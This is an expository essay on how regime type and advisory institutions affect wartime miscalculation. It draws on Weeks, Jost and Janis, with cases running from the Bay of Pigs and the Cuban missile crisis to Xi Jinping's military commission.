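Weeks examined who won and lost wars separately from who started disputes, and extended her data back to the years between the world wars. *Why Putin is Losing*, an analysis from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports her figures for 1921 to 2007. Personalist dictators lost 56–73% of the wars they started, while democracies, and dictatorships whose leaders answered to an elite, lost 26–28%. If personalist dictators also started twice as many wars (an assumption for illustration), they would lose about five times as many in the same period. The roundtable reviewers refer to wars that regimes entered or were involved in,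 so the figures may include some in which the regime was attacked.

Juntas lost three wars out of eight, or 38%, a rate between those of the other two groups. With so few wars, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. The 38% also depends heavily on how one scores Japan, which fought four of the eight. Weeks counted the Pacific War as a defeat and the other three as draws. Weisiger points out that it would be equally reasonable to count Japan's war in China and the border war at Nomonhan as defeats. Juntas would then have lost five out of eight. If all four wars were treated as a single lost one, as Weeks did for Germany's wars in the same period, juntas would have lost three out of five. Either way, they would have lost about as often as personalist rulers.

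A personalist ruler can also lose because his army is bad. Many rulers guard against coups by purging capable officers, stopping neighbouring units from communicating and allowing little realistic training. So part of the gap in defeats comes from what these rulers did to their armies long before the war. But a ruler who has weakened his army has good reason to know that he should not start a war with it.

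Weeks found that personalist leaders were far more likely than others to remain in office after a defeat. Leaders of juntas lost office after defeats at about the same rate as leaders of machines and democracies, so on this measure juntas hold their leaders to account. Sarah Croco's *Peace at What Price?* finds that leaders with a credible link to the decision to fight are significantly more likely to be punished at home for failing to win than leaders who inherited the war.

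### Does the threat of punishment restrain a leader?

Fear of punishment should make a leader more willing to settle a dispute without war. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100 points, and fighting would cost each 10. Each can expect 50 points from war minus its costs, or 40, so each would accept any division that gives it at least 40. If one state has a personalist ruler who feels only 2 points of the cost, he will demand at least 48, which leaves fewer possible settlements. If victory would also bring him private benefits worth 15 points on average, he will demand at least 63. The other side will not concede more than 60, so no settlement is possible. Weeks argues in her reply to Goemans that personalist rule narrows the range of acceptable settlements in this way.

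Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza have argued that insiders can push a leader into war as well as hold him back. For example, a leader might have an 80% chance of being overthrown if he stays at peace and a 30% chance of winning if he goes to war. If victory would cut his risk of overthrow to 10% and defeat would make it certain, his overall risk if he fights is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 100%, or 73%. He improves his chances of staying in power by starting a war that he will probably lose, because his colleagues are already likely to remove him and defeat adds little to that risk. For a secure leader whose risk at peace is only 10%, the same war would raise it to 73%.

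The threat of removal should therefore restrain leaders who are secure at home, but it can tempt insecure ones to gamble on war. Weeks's averages suggest that in machines the restraint usually outweighs the temptation, though averages can hide some desperate gambles. Goemans also objects that a country's regime type usually stays the same for years while its decisions vary. Regime type may help predict how many disputes a country will start in a decade, but it cannot explain why the country attacked in 1938 and not in 1933.

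### Warlike rulers or missing restraints

Personalist rulers may be belligerent for reasons that have little to do with the lack of colleagues who can restrain them. People who fight their way to absolute power are probably more willing than most to use force. Weeks argues that personalist regimes tend to select belligerent leaders and also lack any reliable means of stopping them. The gap between bosses and machines thus reflects both unchecked power and the kind of person who acquires it. Giving a cautious party secretary unchecked power might change his policy much less than the gap implies.

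Jeff Colgan and Weeks argued in a 2015 article that revolutions often bring personalist dictators to power, and that this partly explains the known link between revolution and international conflict. A revolution can both destroy the institutions that would have restrained the new leader and reward people who take risks and use violence.

In a check that Weisiger describes as preliminary, the peaceful record of machines seemed to come mainly from those that were not communist, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party and Kenya after independence. This helps Weeks's case because communist ideology might otherwise explain the record. Weisiger counts 387 of the 627 machine country-years as communist, and if communist leaders believed that history would deliver victory anyway, they had less reason to risk a war, regardless of who could remove them.

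A larger worry is that the four types leave out more country-years than they cover. They cover 2,053, while 1,475 belong to new or unstable regimes and 1,446 to other stable authoritarian governments, including the Gulf monarchies and Iran after 1979. Geddes's data omitted Iran and the Gulf monarchies, but both might reasonably count as machines, because Iran's leaders answer to senior clerics and a Gulf king can lose his throne to his relatives. Nobody can say how adding them would change the results without rerunning the analysis.

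Knowing what a ruler did may also influence how researchers classify him. A historian who knows that a dictator launched a reckless invasion can easily conclude that nobody was able to stop him. Factual questions about appointments and the security forces reduce this risk, but deciding whether a party committee merely approved the ruler's choices still requires judgement. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz have since built a finer measure of personalism that can change from year to year. Researchers can use it to follow one ruler and see whether he starts more disputes as his colleagues lose the power to restrain him, which is a better test than comparing different rulers.

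*Checks and Balances*, a more recent chapter of an online course book, reanalyzes Weeks's data and reaches a different conclusion about machines. It adds an estimate of each leader's personal willingness to use force. The raw rates agree with Weeks's findings. Bosses and strongmen started the most disputes, democracies were among those that started the fewest, and juntas and machines were in between. But in machines and boss regimes, leaders who were more willing to use force were considerably more likely to start a dispute. In democracies, juntas and strongman regimes, the leader's willingness made little or no difference. The chapter concludes that civilian dictatorships restrain their leaders least.

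That conclusion doesn't follow for juntas. If the officers around a leader want to fight, the country may start disputes whether he is a hawk or a dove, so his own willingness to fight will appear to make no difference. His colleagues would still be constraining him, by pushing him towards war. The result for machines is harder to explain this way, since civilian insiders are supposed to stop a hawkish leader. It weakens the claim that machines restrain their leaders as well as democracies do, but it doesn't decisively refute it, because the model leaves out the features of country pairs that Weeks took into account.

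### Whether democracies choose their wars better

In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam similarly argued that democratic leaders fear losing office after a defeat and hear franker advice, so they start wars only when they are confident of winning. Democracies won about 93% of the wars they started after 1815, dictatorships about 60%, and regimes in between, which the book calls oligarchies, about 58%. Sharing power among a few people was evidently not enough to match the democratic record, although the category is the middle of a scale of democracy and includes governments that made decisions in very different ways.

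The democratic figure comes from only about fifteen wars, so a few doubtful cases matter a lot. Alexander Downes challenged it in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009). Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in draws and grouped states that joined a war already under way with states that had been attacked. When Downes included the draws and treated the joiners separately, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Reiter and Stam replied the same year, disputing his choices and standing by their result.

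Leaving out draws is hard to defend in a count of leaders' bad decisions, because a government that starts a war expecting victory and settles for a stalemate after heavy losses has miscalculated. Downes also argued that elections can push leaders into war. His example was Lyndon Johnson, who escalated in Vietnam in 1965 with little confidence of success, partly because he feared that losing South Vietnam would destroy his domestic programme. Johnson's accountability to voters made withdrawal look dangerous, much as a junta leader's accountability to officers can.

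### When nobody controls the army

Weeks's classification of dictatorships rests on the assumption that somebody is in charge. In his review of her book, Downes objected that some civilian governments cannot control their armies, citing mainly Japan in the 1930s but also Germany before 1914. The German government wanted Britain to stay out of a European war, but the army's plan required invading Belgium, which was likely to bring Britain in. Civilian leaders had almost no part in military planning. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow believed that if the chief of staff thought the invasion necessary, diplomacy had to adapt to it.

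Weeks replied that her definition of a junta depends on who can punish the leader, so it includes a government whose civilian prime minister depends on the army's support. Her scheme then again covers Japan, and perhaps Germany. But she agreed that she had not considered whether such mixed governments make worse decisions than juntas made up only of officers. Downes, drawing on the political scientist Risa Brooks, thinks they might. When civilians and officers compete for power and want different things, each side hides information from the other. Neither can then judge the country's chances properly, and it may be unclear who has the final say.

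Egypt in 1967 fits this description, although Weeks classed its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, as a strongman who answered to no one. In Brooks's account, Nasser was struggling for power with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, who controlled the intelligence agencies and kept them so busy spying on Nasser's allies that they learned little about Israel. Amer sent troops into the Sinai without consulting Nasser. Historians still disagree about which of them was responsible for closing the Straits of Tiran, which Israel regarded as a cause for war. After the defeat, Nasser stayed in office and purged his rivals in the army. Weeks accepted that the case was hard to classify and left it to specialists on Egypt. Her theory correctly predicts that Egypt would lose and Nasser would stay in office, but if Brooks is right, Nasser and Amer could each take Egypt to war without the other being able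 to prevent it.

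## How advice reaches the leader: crises in 152 countries

A leader who fears punishment for losing a war still needs good information to judge whether he would lose it. In *Bureaucracies at War*, Jost argues that miscalculation depends less on regime type than on how information reaches the leader. Egypt in 1967 would fit his argument well, because its intelligence agencies were too busy spying on Nasser's allies to learn much about Israel. Jost assumes that leaders have the final say on war in both democracies and dictatorships, so the officials around them can advise but not veto. His evidence is therefore about the quality of a leader's information, not anyone's power to stop him.

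### Who can reach the leader and who can check the reports

A leader considering an attack needs to know how determined the other side is, what it might accept instead, and how the two armies compare. Diplomats usually know most about the other side's resolve and terms, and defence officials about the armies. Jost classifies states by whether their agencies can get information to the leader and whether they can see and challenge one another's information.

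| Institutions | Can agencies reach the leader? | Can they check one another? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Yes | Yes | Well-informed officials can turn against the leader |
| Siloed | Yes | No | Nobody corrects a biased report |
| Fragmented | Barely | Barely | The leader misses what officials know |
| Dictatorial | Barely | Yes | Agencies compare notes that the leader never sees |

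Dictatorial institutions are so rare that the book covers them only briefly. The name is misleading, because a dictatorship can have any of the four types of institution.

Under integrated institutions, officials have a reason to look for information, since it may change the decision. A diplomat who has seen the same reports as the army can also object if it overstates its chances. Jost thinks it helps that the two professions see the world differently, because people trained to negotiate and people trained to fight will contest each other's claims.

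A leader with siloed institutions gets a lot of information, but nobody tests each agency's claims before they reach him. He gets little from fragmented institutions, where officials whose work cannot affect a decision stop building expertise. Jost says in a 2025 ChinaTalk podcast interview, *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, that these officials instead try to find out what the leader thinks and look for evidence that confirms it. If that fails, he says, they write something so bland that it is safe whatever happens.

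Suppose that half of the attacks a government considers are sound, and that the army recommends every sound one. If the foreign ministry can challenge the army, the army also recommends 20% of the unsound ones. An attack the army recommends then has an 83% chance of being sound (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). If nobody can challenge the army and it recommends 60% of the unsound attacks, the chance falls to 63%. If officials recommend whatever the leader seems to want, the chance is 50%, the same as with no advice. A leader who trusts the recommendation in all three systems as much as the first one warrants will be 83% confident each time.

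A leader who understood this could discount the advice. He would still make mistakes for lack of information, but he would not be overconfident. Jost accepts this in theory but argues that people like hearing that they are right, so they discount too little. In this account, false confidence requires both a distorted report and a leader who trusts it too much.

### Counting the crises that failed

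The book's data set covers 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. For an earlier version, which ended in 2012, *Decision by Design* (Jost, 2018) catalogued 857 decision-making and coordinating bodies and 5,339 chief executives, defence ministers, foreign ministers and senior intelligence advisers. Records like these show who belonged to the bodies in which the leader made decisions, and whether the agencies met with one another at lower levels.

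During much of Khrushchev's rule, neither the Soviet foreign ministry nor the KGB belonged to the Presidium or the Defence Council. Pakistan in the 1990s had a cabinet committee where diplomats, officers and intelligence officials could all speak to the prime minister, but they had few ways to share information with each other beforehand. After India set up a National Security Council in the late 1990s, it added coordinators and committees to help its agencies share information.

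Formal membership is a weaker guide to how advice reaches a leader who makes decisions elsewhere. Lyndon Johnson kept the American National Security Council but made his main decisions on Vietnam over lunch. Mastro describes those lunches as "siloed" in one sentence and as "fragmentation" in the next, which suggests that even specialists can't always clearly separate the two types.

Jost judges each crisis by whether the state had achieved its leader's aims by the end. A crisis can therefore count as a failure even when the army takes every town it was ordered to take, as happened with China in Vietnam in 1979. The measure also doesn't account for scale. Jost classes China's handling of the 2001 dispute over an American aircraft as a miscalculation, though it did very little harm compared with the American war in Vietnam.

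He found that states with integrated institutions were significantly less likely than states with siloed or fragmented ones to start crises in which they missed their core objectives. His statistical chapter also considers rival explanations, including whether leaders are accountable, whether agencies pursue their own interests, and how large the decision-making body is. Mastro thinks the book's biggest statistical contribution is its finding that institutional design predicts crisis decisions better than regime type does.

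A state can do well on this measure by choosing its crises better or by starting fewer of them. Both may be happening, since the 2018 study found a strong negative relationship between the strength of a state's advisory institutions and how often it got into crises. This finding gives a partial measure of the wars that governments avoided.

The result also helps explain why adding people did so little in the experiments on hawkish biases. The members of those groups all had the same facts. In Jost's account, advisers bring different facts and different outlooks, and he argues that having more participants does little good without both.

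### Why leaders choose worse advice

Even if integrated institutions work better, many leaders do without them. Jost's explanation is that officials who know enough to help a leader can also use that knowledge against him. They can leak to the press, supply his rivals with arguments or, in some countries, overthrow him. Leaders tend to choose integrated institutions only when they don't fear their own officials.

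A leader who does fear the agencies has to decide how much he needs them. If he faces serious threats from abroad, he is likely to choose siloed institutions, which give him information while keeping the agencies apart. If his survival depends on domestic policy, he can do without their advice and will tend towards fragmented institutions. Mastro thinks Donald Trump, with his domestic focus, is following the same logic.

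Leaders often act on these calculations. Nearly two in five of those in office since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another. Most of them did so years after taking office, and over a third did so more than once, so the choice isn't simply a matter of personality.

Mao Zedong is the clearest example. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) compares his handling of two crises seven years apart. In the spring of 1962, after the Great Leap Forward had wrecked China's economy, Chiang Kai-shek was preparing to attack the mainland from Taiwan. Mao called meetings at which diplomats and officers spoke fairly candidly. The diplomats suspected that Chiang lacked American support, and their ambassador in Warsaw obtained an assurance of this, which President Kennedy had personally approved. Mao mobilised troops openly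 but did not attack.

Over the next few years Mao began to fear that the party would abandon the revolution after his death, and in the Cultural Revolution he broke up the system that had informed him. In March 1969 he had Soviet troops ambushed on the border, expecting Moscow to back down. Some of his diplomats privately doubted that the Soviet threat was severe enough to justify the ambush. The Soviet Union escalated instead, opening a second front in the west by August and making veiled nuclear threats by the autumn.

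Because leaders choose their advisers for political reasons, a simple comparison of well-advised and badly advised leaders is misleading. In a hypothetical group of 100 secure and 100 insecure leaders who each start one crisis, the secure leaders fail 40% of the time and the insecure 60%, whatever advice they get. If 80 of the secure leaders and 20 of the insecure ones choose integrated institutions, leaders with those institutions will fail in 44 crises out of 100 and the rest in 56. The institutions would appear to prevent 12 failures in every 100 crises even though they had no effect.

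Insecurity might well have its own effect, if Goemans and Chiozza are right that it can tempt a leader to gamble on war. Alliances may be another confounder. According to Mastro, Jost found that allies of the United States were more likely to adopt integrated institutions. These allies may also do better in crises because they have American help.

Comparing Mao at different times removes differences of personality and country, but not this problem. His fear of his colleagues grew in the same years that his information got worse, and in 1962 the recent famine gave him a reason to be cautious. The same problem affects any comparison of committees with single leaders. Strong councils tend to survive under leaders who feel safe, and giving a frightened leader the same council might achieve little, since he could stop attending its meetings.

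### Eisenhower's council and Johnson's lunches

US presidents Dwight Eisenhower and Lyndon Johnson make a useful comparison because they governed under the same constitution and had the same National Security Council. Eisenhower, a retired general, had little reason to fear that his officers and diplomats would outmanoeuvre him, and he used the council regularly. A Planning Board of officials from the main departments prepared the council's papers, so the departments had to deal with one another's objections before the president heard the case.

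In August 1958 China began shelling Jinmen, a small island near the mainland coast that Chiang's government held. Eisenhower heard from the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA, among others. He had the navy escort supply ships towards the island but did not attack the mainland, and American and Chinese diplomats resumed talks in Warsaw. Chiang kept the island, and the crisis ended without a wider war. Jost and Mastro credit the council with much of this outcome.

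Johnson took office in November 1963 after Kennedy's assassination and inherited a reasonably good advisory system, along with officials who had been loyal to Kennedy. He cared most about civil rights and the Great Society, his programme of social reform, and he believed that officials would leak information to damage him. He later said that Council meetings leaked "like a sieve". He moved the important discussions to a Tuesday lunch with a few senior advisers, which never leaked.

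People with doubts about Vietnam lost their chance to be heard. According to ChinaTalk's interview, George Ball and Allen Whiting at the State Department and Chester Cooper on the council's staff all had serious misgivings in 1964. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, stopped experts' memoranda from reaching the president. Officials had also run several war games on escalation, which predicted that it would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South.

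In late January 1965 McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent Johnson the "Fork in the Road" memorandum. They argued that existing policy was leading to defeat and that he had to either use more force or negotiate a way out. They favoured force. Jost regards this as the decisive moment of the war. Bundy was a hawk, and with so few people involved, Johnson received an analysis that largely reflected Bundy's views. The bombing campaign began within weeks and large ground forces followed.

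Both men later admitted their mistakes. McNamara wrote that they had been "terribly wrong". Bundy wrote in an unpublished draft that his greatest mistake in the job was his shallow analysis, and accepted that the United States could have contained communism in Asia with far smaller losses. McNamara also claimed that the government had lacked experts on Southeast Asia. Jost rejects this because the experts existed and McNamara had blocked their papers.

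It is still uncertain whether better advice would have kept Johnson out of the war. If Downes is right that Johnson expected little success and escalated to protect his domestic programme, another pessimistic forecast would only have confirmed what he already believed. But Bundy's second thoughts were about the alternatives, and a fuller debate could have tested whether withdrawal would have been as damaging, abroad and at home, as Johnson assumed. A president who knows his chances are poor can still choose badly if he overestimates the harm the alternatives would do.

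The two crises also differed in ways unrelated to how the presidents got advice. In 1958 Eisenhower had a strong navy and had to help an ally hold an island against an opponent who could stop shelling at any time. Johnson was trying to save a weak government from an insurgency. Eisenhower might have done badly in Vietnam even with the best possible council, so the comparison is more useful for illustrating how information gets lost than for measuring how much the loss matters.

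### Nehru, Sharif and Deng

Jawaharlal Nehru inherited advisory institutions modelled on Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence. He dismantled much of this system to protect his domestic programme and keep control of the defence and intelligence services. Before China attacked and defeated India in 1962, the defence officials who doubted that Nehru's border outposts would hold had less influence than his civilian advisers.

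Poor communication inside a government can also mislead the enemy. Casler and Jost (2025) argue in *Lost in Transmission* that India's institutions degraded the messages it sent China during the 1962 negotiations. A government in that position may not know what it has told the other side. By the 2001–2002 confrontation with Pakistan, India had its National Security Council, and Jost judges that India handled that crisis much better.

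Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, could consult his diplomats in 1999 but had no good way to check the army's plans against what they knew. He approved an operation to seize heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, believing that other countries would not react strongly. Pakistan's diplomats knew that they would. The reaction left Pakistan isolated, and its troops withdrew. Pakistani governments had kept their agencies apart for decades because they feared coups. The fear was reasonable, since the army overthrew Sharif that October, but separating the agencies had worsened the advice he received and did not prevent the coup.

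Of these cases, Deng Xiaoping's attack on Vietnam in 1979 is the strongest evidence against the view that sharing power is enough. Mao was dead, China was no longer a personalist regime in Weeks's sense, and Deng had rivals, including the party chairman, Hua Guofeng. But the leaders had not repaired the links to their officials that the Cultural Revolution had destroyed, partly because they were still competing for power.

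Deng wanted to punish Vietnam for invading Cambodia and for its ties with the Soviet Union. He modeled his plan on the short war of 1962, in which China's army had impressed India. By 1979 the army was in poor condition. Deng seems to have realized this in January, mostly through informal conversations, because people were afraid to be frank in formal meetings. By then he had committed to the invasion. President Jimmy Carter also advised him against it, both privately and in front of aides, and suggested moving troops to the border instead. The army eventually reached its objectives, slowly and with heavy casualties, and Vietnamese leaders concluded that they had taught China a lesson.

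Some historians doubt that this was a miscalculation. Joseph Torigian has suggested that Deng used an unpopular war to show that he controlled the army, and Xiaoming Zhang has suggested that he wanted to expose the army's weaknesses and force reform. Jost replies that the main evidence for the reform motive is a speech from near the end of the fighting, when Deng had reason to make excuses. Jost also points out that Deng planned the war closely himself, which was a dangerous way to gain authority if he expected it to go badly. Neither reply rules out a mixture of motives. A leader can gain politically at home from a war that fails abroad, and a count of strategic objectives does not include that gain.

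### When officials are wrong, or the leader won't listen

Mastro objects that Jost gives officials too much credit. She cites the political scientist Erik Gartzke's argument that war has too many variables for any leader or bureaucracy to account for, and notes that bad reports do not always come from laziness or deceit.

Jost's theory can hold even if officials are often wrong, provided that they make different mistakes and can correct each other. It is less convincing when they all make the same mistake. Sharing information may even make this more likely, because agencies that read one another's reports can come to rely on the same doubtful source. The leader then mistakes their agreement for independent confirmation. Integrated institutions therefore need some protection for dissent as well as good communication.

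Her other main objection is that leaders may discount good information. She draws on Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders judge an adversary's intentions mostly by vivid personal impressions, while intelligence organisations concentrate on their area of expertise, typically military capabilities. A leader can give little weight to an accurate report because he has met the other side's president and trusts his own impression of him.

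Two of Jost's own cases support Mastro. Deng knew about the state of his army before the invasion, and Carter had told him plainly what Washington thought. Ball got a hearing with Johnson in the spring of 1965, though Jost considers his influence by then minimal. In both cases the warning came after the leader had staked his reputation on going ahead. Access may therefore matter most early, before a leader has a policy to defend. Mastro also asks which kinds of bureaucracy can assemble information fastest in a crisis, and how much information is enough. A thorough system may be of little use if consulting everyone takes a week and the leader must decide by tomorrow.

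### China's command under Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party commands China's armed forces. Jost believes Xi inherited siloed institutions, with the military on one side and the civilian agencies on the other. Xi created a National Security Commission early in his first term, but in Jost's view it was largely an older group under a new name, and it has dealt more with domestic than foreign affairs. Xi has also strengthened his direct control of the military. Officers can report straight to him without a diplomat or civilian analyst having to vet what they say.

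The commission has also shrunk. In October 2022, six officers served on it under Xi. By the end of January 2026, five of them had lost their posts or come under investigation, including Zhang Youxia, who had fought against Vietnam and was one of the few senior generals with combat experience. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, was known for his discipline and anti-corruption work in the military, not for planning operations.

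These removals could either lower or raise the risk of a war over Taiwan. An invasion across the strait would be extremely complicated, and losing experienced commanders makes it harder, so Xi has reason to wait. But he would need someone to tell him that his forces weren't ready, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear may say they are ready anyway. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* lists fragmented intelligence channels and a reluctance to pass bad news upward among the obstacles on the Chinese side.

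Jost is more cautious and declines to predict what Xi will do about Taiwan. Most of the evidence of fear comes from junior officials, and outsiders know little about what ministers and generals tell Xi in private. Filling the commission's empty seats would not necessarily help, since its officers would still have no civilian agency checking their claims. A return to collective leadership would not solve the problem by itself either. In a 2021 lecture, *Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in Chinese Foreign Policy*, Jost argued that China's past miscalculations came from relations between leaders and their advisers rather than from a loss of political accountability.

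If officials filter what Xi hears, foreign governments cannot rely on them to pass on a warning, and Jost suggests that meeting Xi directly may be one of the few ways to correct a mistaken belief. He worries more about the succession than most commentators do, because whoever follows Xi will probably be insecure at first and will inherit the same divided institutions, much as Deng did before he attacked Vietnam.

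## Kennedy's advisers and Cuba, 1961 and 1962

Within three months of taking office in January 1961, John F. Kennedy approved a CIA plan he had inherited for an invasion of Cuba, which failed in days. In October 1962, he and mostly the same advisers learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and they got the missiles removed without a war. Both times, the advisers could argue with Kennedy but could not block him. The comparison therefore shows what a president may gain from better argument without giving up any of his power to decide.

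### The landing at the Bay of Pigs

President Eisenhower formally began the programme against Fidel Castro in March 1960, according to the CIA's official history. The CIA first planned to send guerrillas into Cuba secretly. The teaching case *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* recounts that Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, found no organised underground for them to join, so the planners turned to a landing. In mid-November, according to another volume of the CIA history, they judged that landing 1,500 to 3,000 men to seize a beach and an airstrip was "unachievable" unless the Defense Department joined in. Five months later the CIA attempted a landing as its own operation, with about 1,200 Cuban exiles.

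On 11 March 1961 Bissell gave Kennedy a paper, summarised in a chronology from the A-Mark Foundation, with four ways of using the exiles. The CIA preferred a landing near the town of Trinidad, beside hills suited to guerrilla war. Kennedy wanted something less conspicuous, so the planners chose the Bay of Pigs, where swamps separated the beaches from the hills. Washington also wanted to be able to deny involvement, a condition the CIA's historian called an "albatross" around the planners' necks. An air strike on 15 April left some of Castro's planes intact, and Kennedy called off a second one to keep the American role hidden.

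The exiles landed on 17 April. Castro's forces defeated them within three days, killing more than a hundred and capturing most of the others, whom the United States later ransomed with money and medical supplies, according to a lecture on HSTalks. These losses were small for a great power. The invasion did more harm the following year, because it had given Cuba and the Soviet Union good reason to expect another.

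### Doubts that did not reach the meetings

In *Groupthink*, Janis identified the beliefs behind the plan. Kennedy and his advisers thought that nobody would trace the invasion to the United States, that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that Castro's army could not dislodge the exiles, and that he would fail to put down uprisings in support of them. They were wrong on every point, and none of the advisers questioned the CIA about Castro's weaknesses.

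Several people objected to the plan. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, sent a strong memorandum to Kennedy and to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, but by his own account he raised only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion at Kennedy's invitation. Kennedy then moved to the next item without asking for reactions. Three more officials, including Rusk's intelligence chief, had strong objections that Rusk never passed on to the group.

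Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone, but he let CIA officials rebut each doubt immediately instead of asking who shared it. At the most important meeting, he went round the table for a vote but did not call on Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about. His brother Robert, the attorney general, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him to stop objecting because the president had made up his mind.

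### Janis's theory

Janis thought that these men had fallen into groupthink. He believed the danger is greatest when members of a close group share the same values and face an intensely stressful crisis. His remedies imply that the danger also grows when the group is isolated from outside opinion and when its leader announces a preference early.

Janis described eight symptoms of groupthink. Members of the group feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and think of the enemy as too evil, weak or stupid to deal with seriously. They press doubters to conform, keep quiet about their own doubts and mistake silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", who protect the leader and their colleagues from unwelcome information, as Robert Kennedy and Rusk did.

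Janis thought that closeness makes people absorb a group's outlook until they no longer want to criticise it. He accepted that members who feel secure in a group also have less reason to fear punishment for speaking up, so one might expect them to argue more. Schlesinger doesn't fit Janis's account well, because he held on to his objections, wrote them down and later regretted his silence. Robert Kennedy's warning to him looks more like an instruction to obey a president who had decided, which could happen even in a group whose members disliked one another.

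Janis recommended nine remedies. The leader should hold back his own preference, ask every member to criticise proposals, and accept criticism himself. Separate groups should work on the same question, members should consult trusted colleagues in their departments, and outside experts should challenge the core group. Someone should play devil's advocate at each meeting. The group should spend time on the rival's warning signals and possible intentions, sometimes split up to work separately, and hold a "second-chance" meeting before the final choice. Janis admitted that these steps could take up time in a crisis and increase the risk of leaks.

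He took many of these practices from Kennedy's handling of the missile crisis, which he considered a model of group decision-making. None of the practices gives an adviser a veto.

### Political calculation and a bad briefing

Roderick Kramer re-examined the case using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis did not have. In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), he concludes that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis thought. He argues that Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences and wanted above all to avoid losses that would damage his reputation.

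Bissell appealed to that concern when he argued for the invasion. If the government disbanded the exiles, he warned in a paper that the A-Mark Foundation quotes, they would talk to the press and embarrass the United States. If it used them, they had a good chance of overthrowing Castro or at least of starting a damaging civil war. This presented the choice as one between a certain loss and a gamble, much like the 600-lives puzzle when it is worded in terms of deaths. Most people given that wording choose the gamble.

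The plan also looked more likely to succeed than it was. According to the A-Mark Foundation, officials at a CIA briefing in January 1961 said there was a "very high" likelihood that the force could hold its ground long enough to bring in a provisional government. The planners had earlier thought a larger landing impossible without the Pentagon, but few outsiders knew this until long afterwards. Peter Kornbluh, who wrote a book on the declassified record, told the Miami Herald that this disclosure was new.

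Even if Kramer is right, honest advice about the chance of success could have stopped the invasion without changing Kennedy's motives. Suppose that disbanding the exiles would have cost him 10 points of political standing, while a successful invasion would have gained him 30 and a failed one would have lost him 40. He should then have invaded only if he thought the chance of success was above 43%. At a 70% chance, invading would have gained him 9 points on average. At 20%, it would have lost him 26, compared with 10 for disbanding the exiles.

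't Hart, Stern and Sundelius's *Beyond Groupthink* (1997) includes a chapter on "newgroup syndrome", the idea that people who have only just begun working together lack settled ways of disagreeing and look to the leader for cues. This fits Kennedy's team, which had been in office for under three months. It is almost the opposite of Janis's explanation, which depends on a close-knit circle, although both predict silence in meetings. A single failure cannot show which explanation is right, and researchers have since tested groupthink statistically on larger sets of decisions.

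### From an air strike to a blockade

Photographs from a U-2 spy plane reached Kennedy on the morning of 16 October 1962. He called in the advisers who became known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, and recorded their meetings. The historian Sheldon Stern, who has written three books on the recordings, describes the first meeting in *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)* (History News Network). He writes that fifteen men spoke with little regard for rank and repeatedly disagreed with the president, sometimes almost rudely.

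Attacking the missiles was a serious option from the start. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that any strike had to come before the missiles could fire, which was a reason to hurry. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, admitted that bombing would not destroy all of them. Rusk warned that if the Soviets launched those missiles, the result would be general nuclear war. Robert Kennedy later said that a decision made in three hours would have had much graver consequences. When the first tapes became public, the political scientist Richard Neustadt told The Harvard Crimson (1983) that the recordings gave this remark "bite".

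The ExComm had days rather than hours to decide, and it kept the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret while it argued. Kennedy noted in a private recording that by the night of 18 October opinion had moved from an air strike towards a blockade. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, still wanted the strike. In his introduction to a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (2024), Thomas Blanton repeats Theodore Sorensen's recollection that colleagues asked Acheson about the consequences. Acheson said he expected the Soviets to destroy the American missiles in Turkey. The United States would then have to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union, after which he hoped cooler heads would prevail.

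On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, whose aircraft would have carried out the strike, told Kennedy that it would succeed but would probably miss some of the known missiles. If there had been thirty missiles, even a 95% chance of destroying each one would have given only about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of destroying them all. Robert Kennedy opposed the strike because it resembled Pearl Harbor and because the Soviet response could lead to nuclear war. The next day the president announced a blockade, which he called a quarantine.

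In a week of argument, the ExComm had found a less dangerous option and the weak point of the popular one, but it had not corrected every mistake. Stern points out that nobody at the first meeting suggested that Khrushchev might be protecting Cuba from the administration's own covert campaign, which included plots to kill Castro. Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the ExComm wrongly treated the missiles as part of a scheme against West Berlin, and that the White House punished Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, for favouring a peaceful settlement.

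Her first point counts against Janis, who wanted groups to study their rivals' intentions. Her second needs qualifying, because the attack on Stevenson appeared in a magazine after the crisis and could not have silenced him during it, though it may well have discouraged other advisers from dissenting later. According to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022), later accounts indicate that Kennedy had conferred with the reporters while they were writing the story. Kennedy's aides blamed Stevenson for suggesting a trade involving the missiles in Turkey, although Kennedy had secretly made such a trade himself.

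### The missiles in Turkey

On Friday 26 October Khrushchev offered privately to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, Stern uses the recordings to show that there was a deal, concealed for decades by the accepted story that Robert Kennedy had cleverly suggested answering the first letter and ignoring the second.

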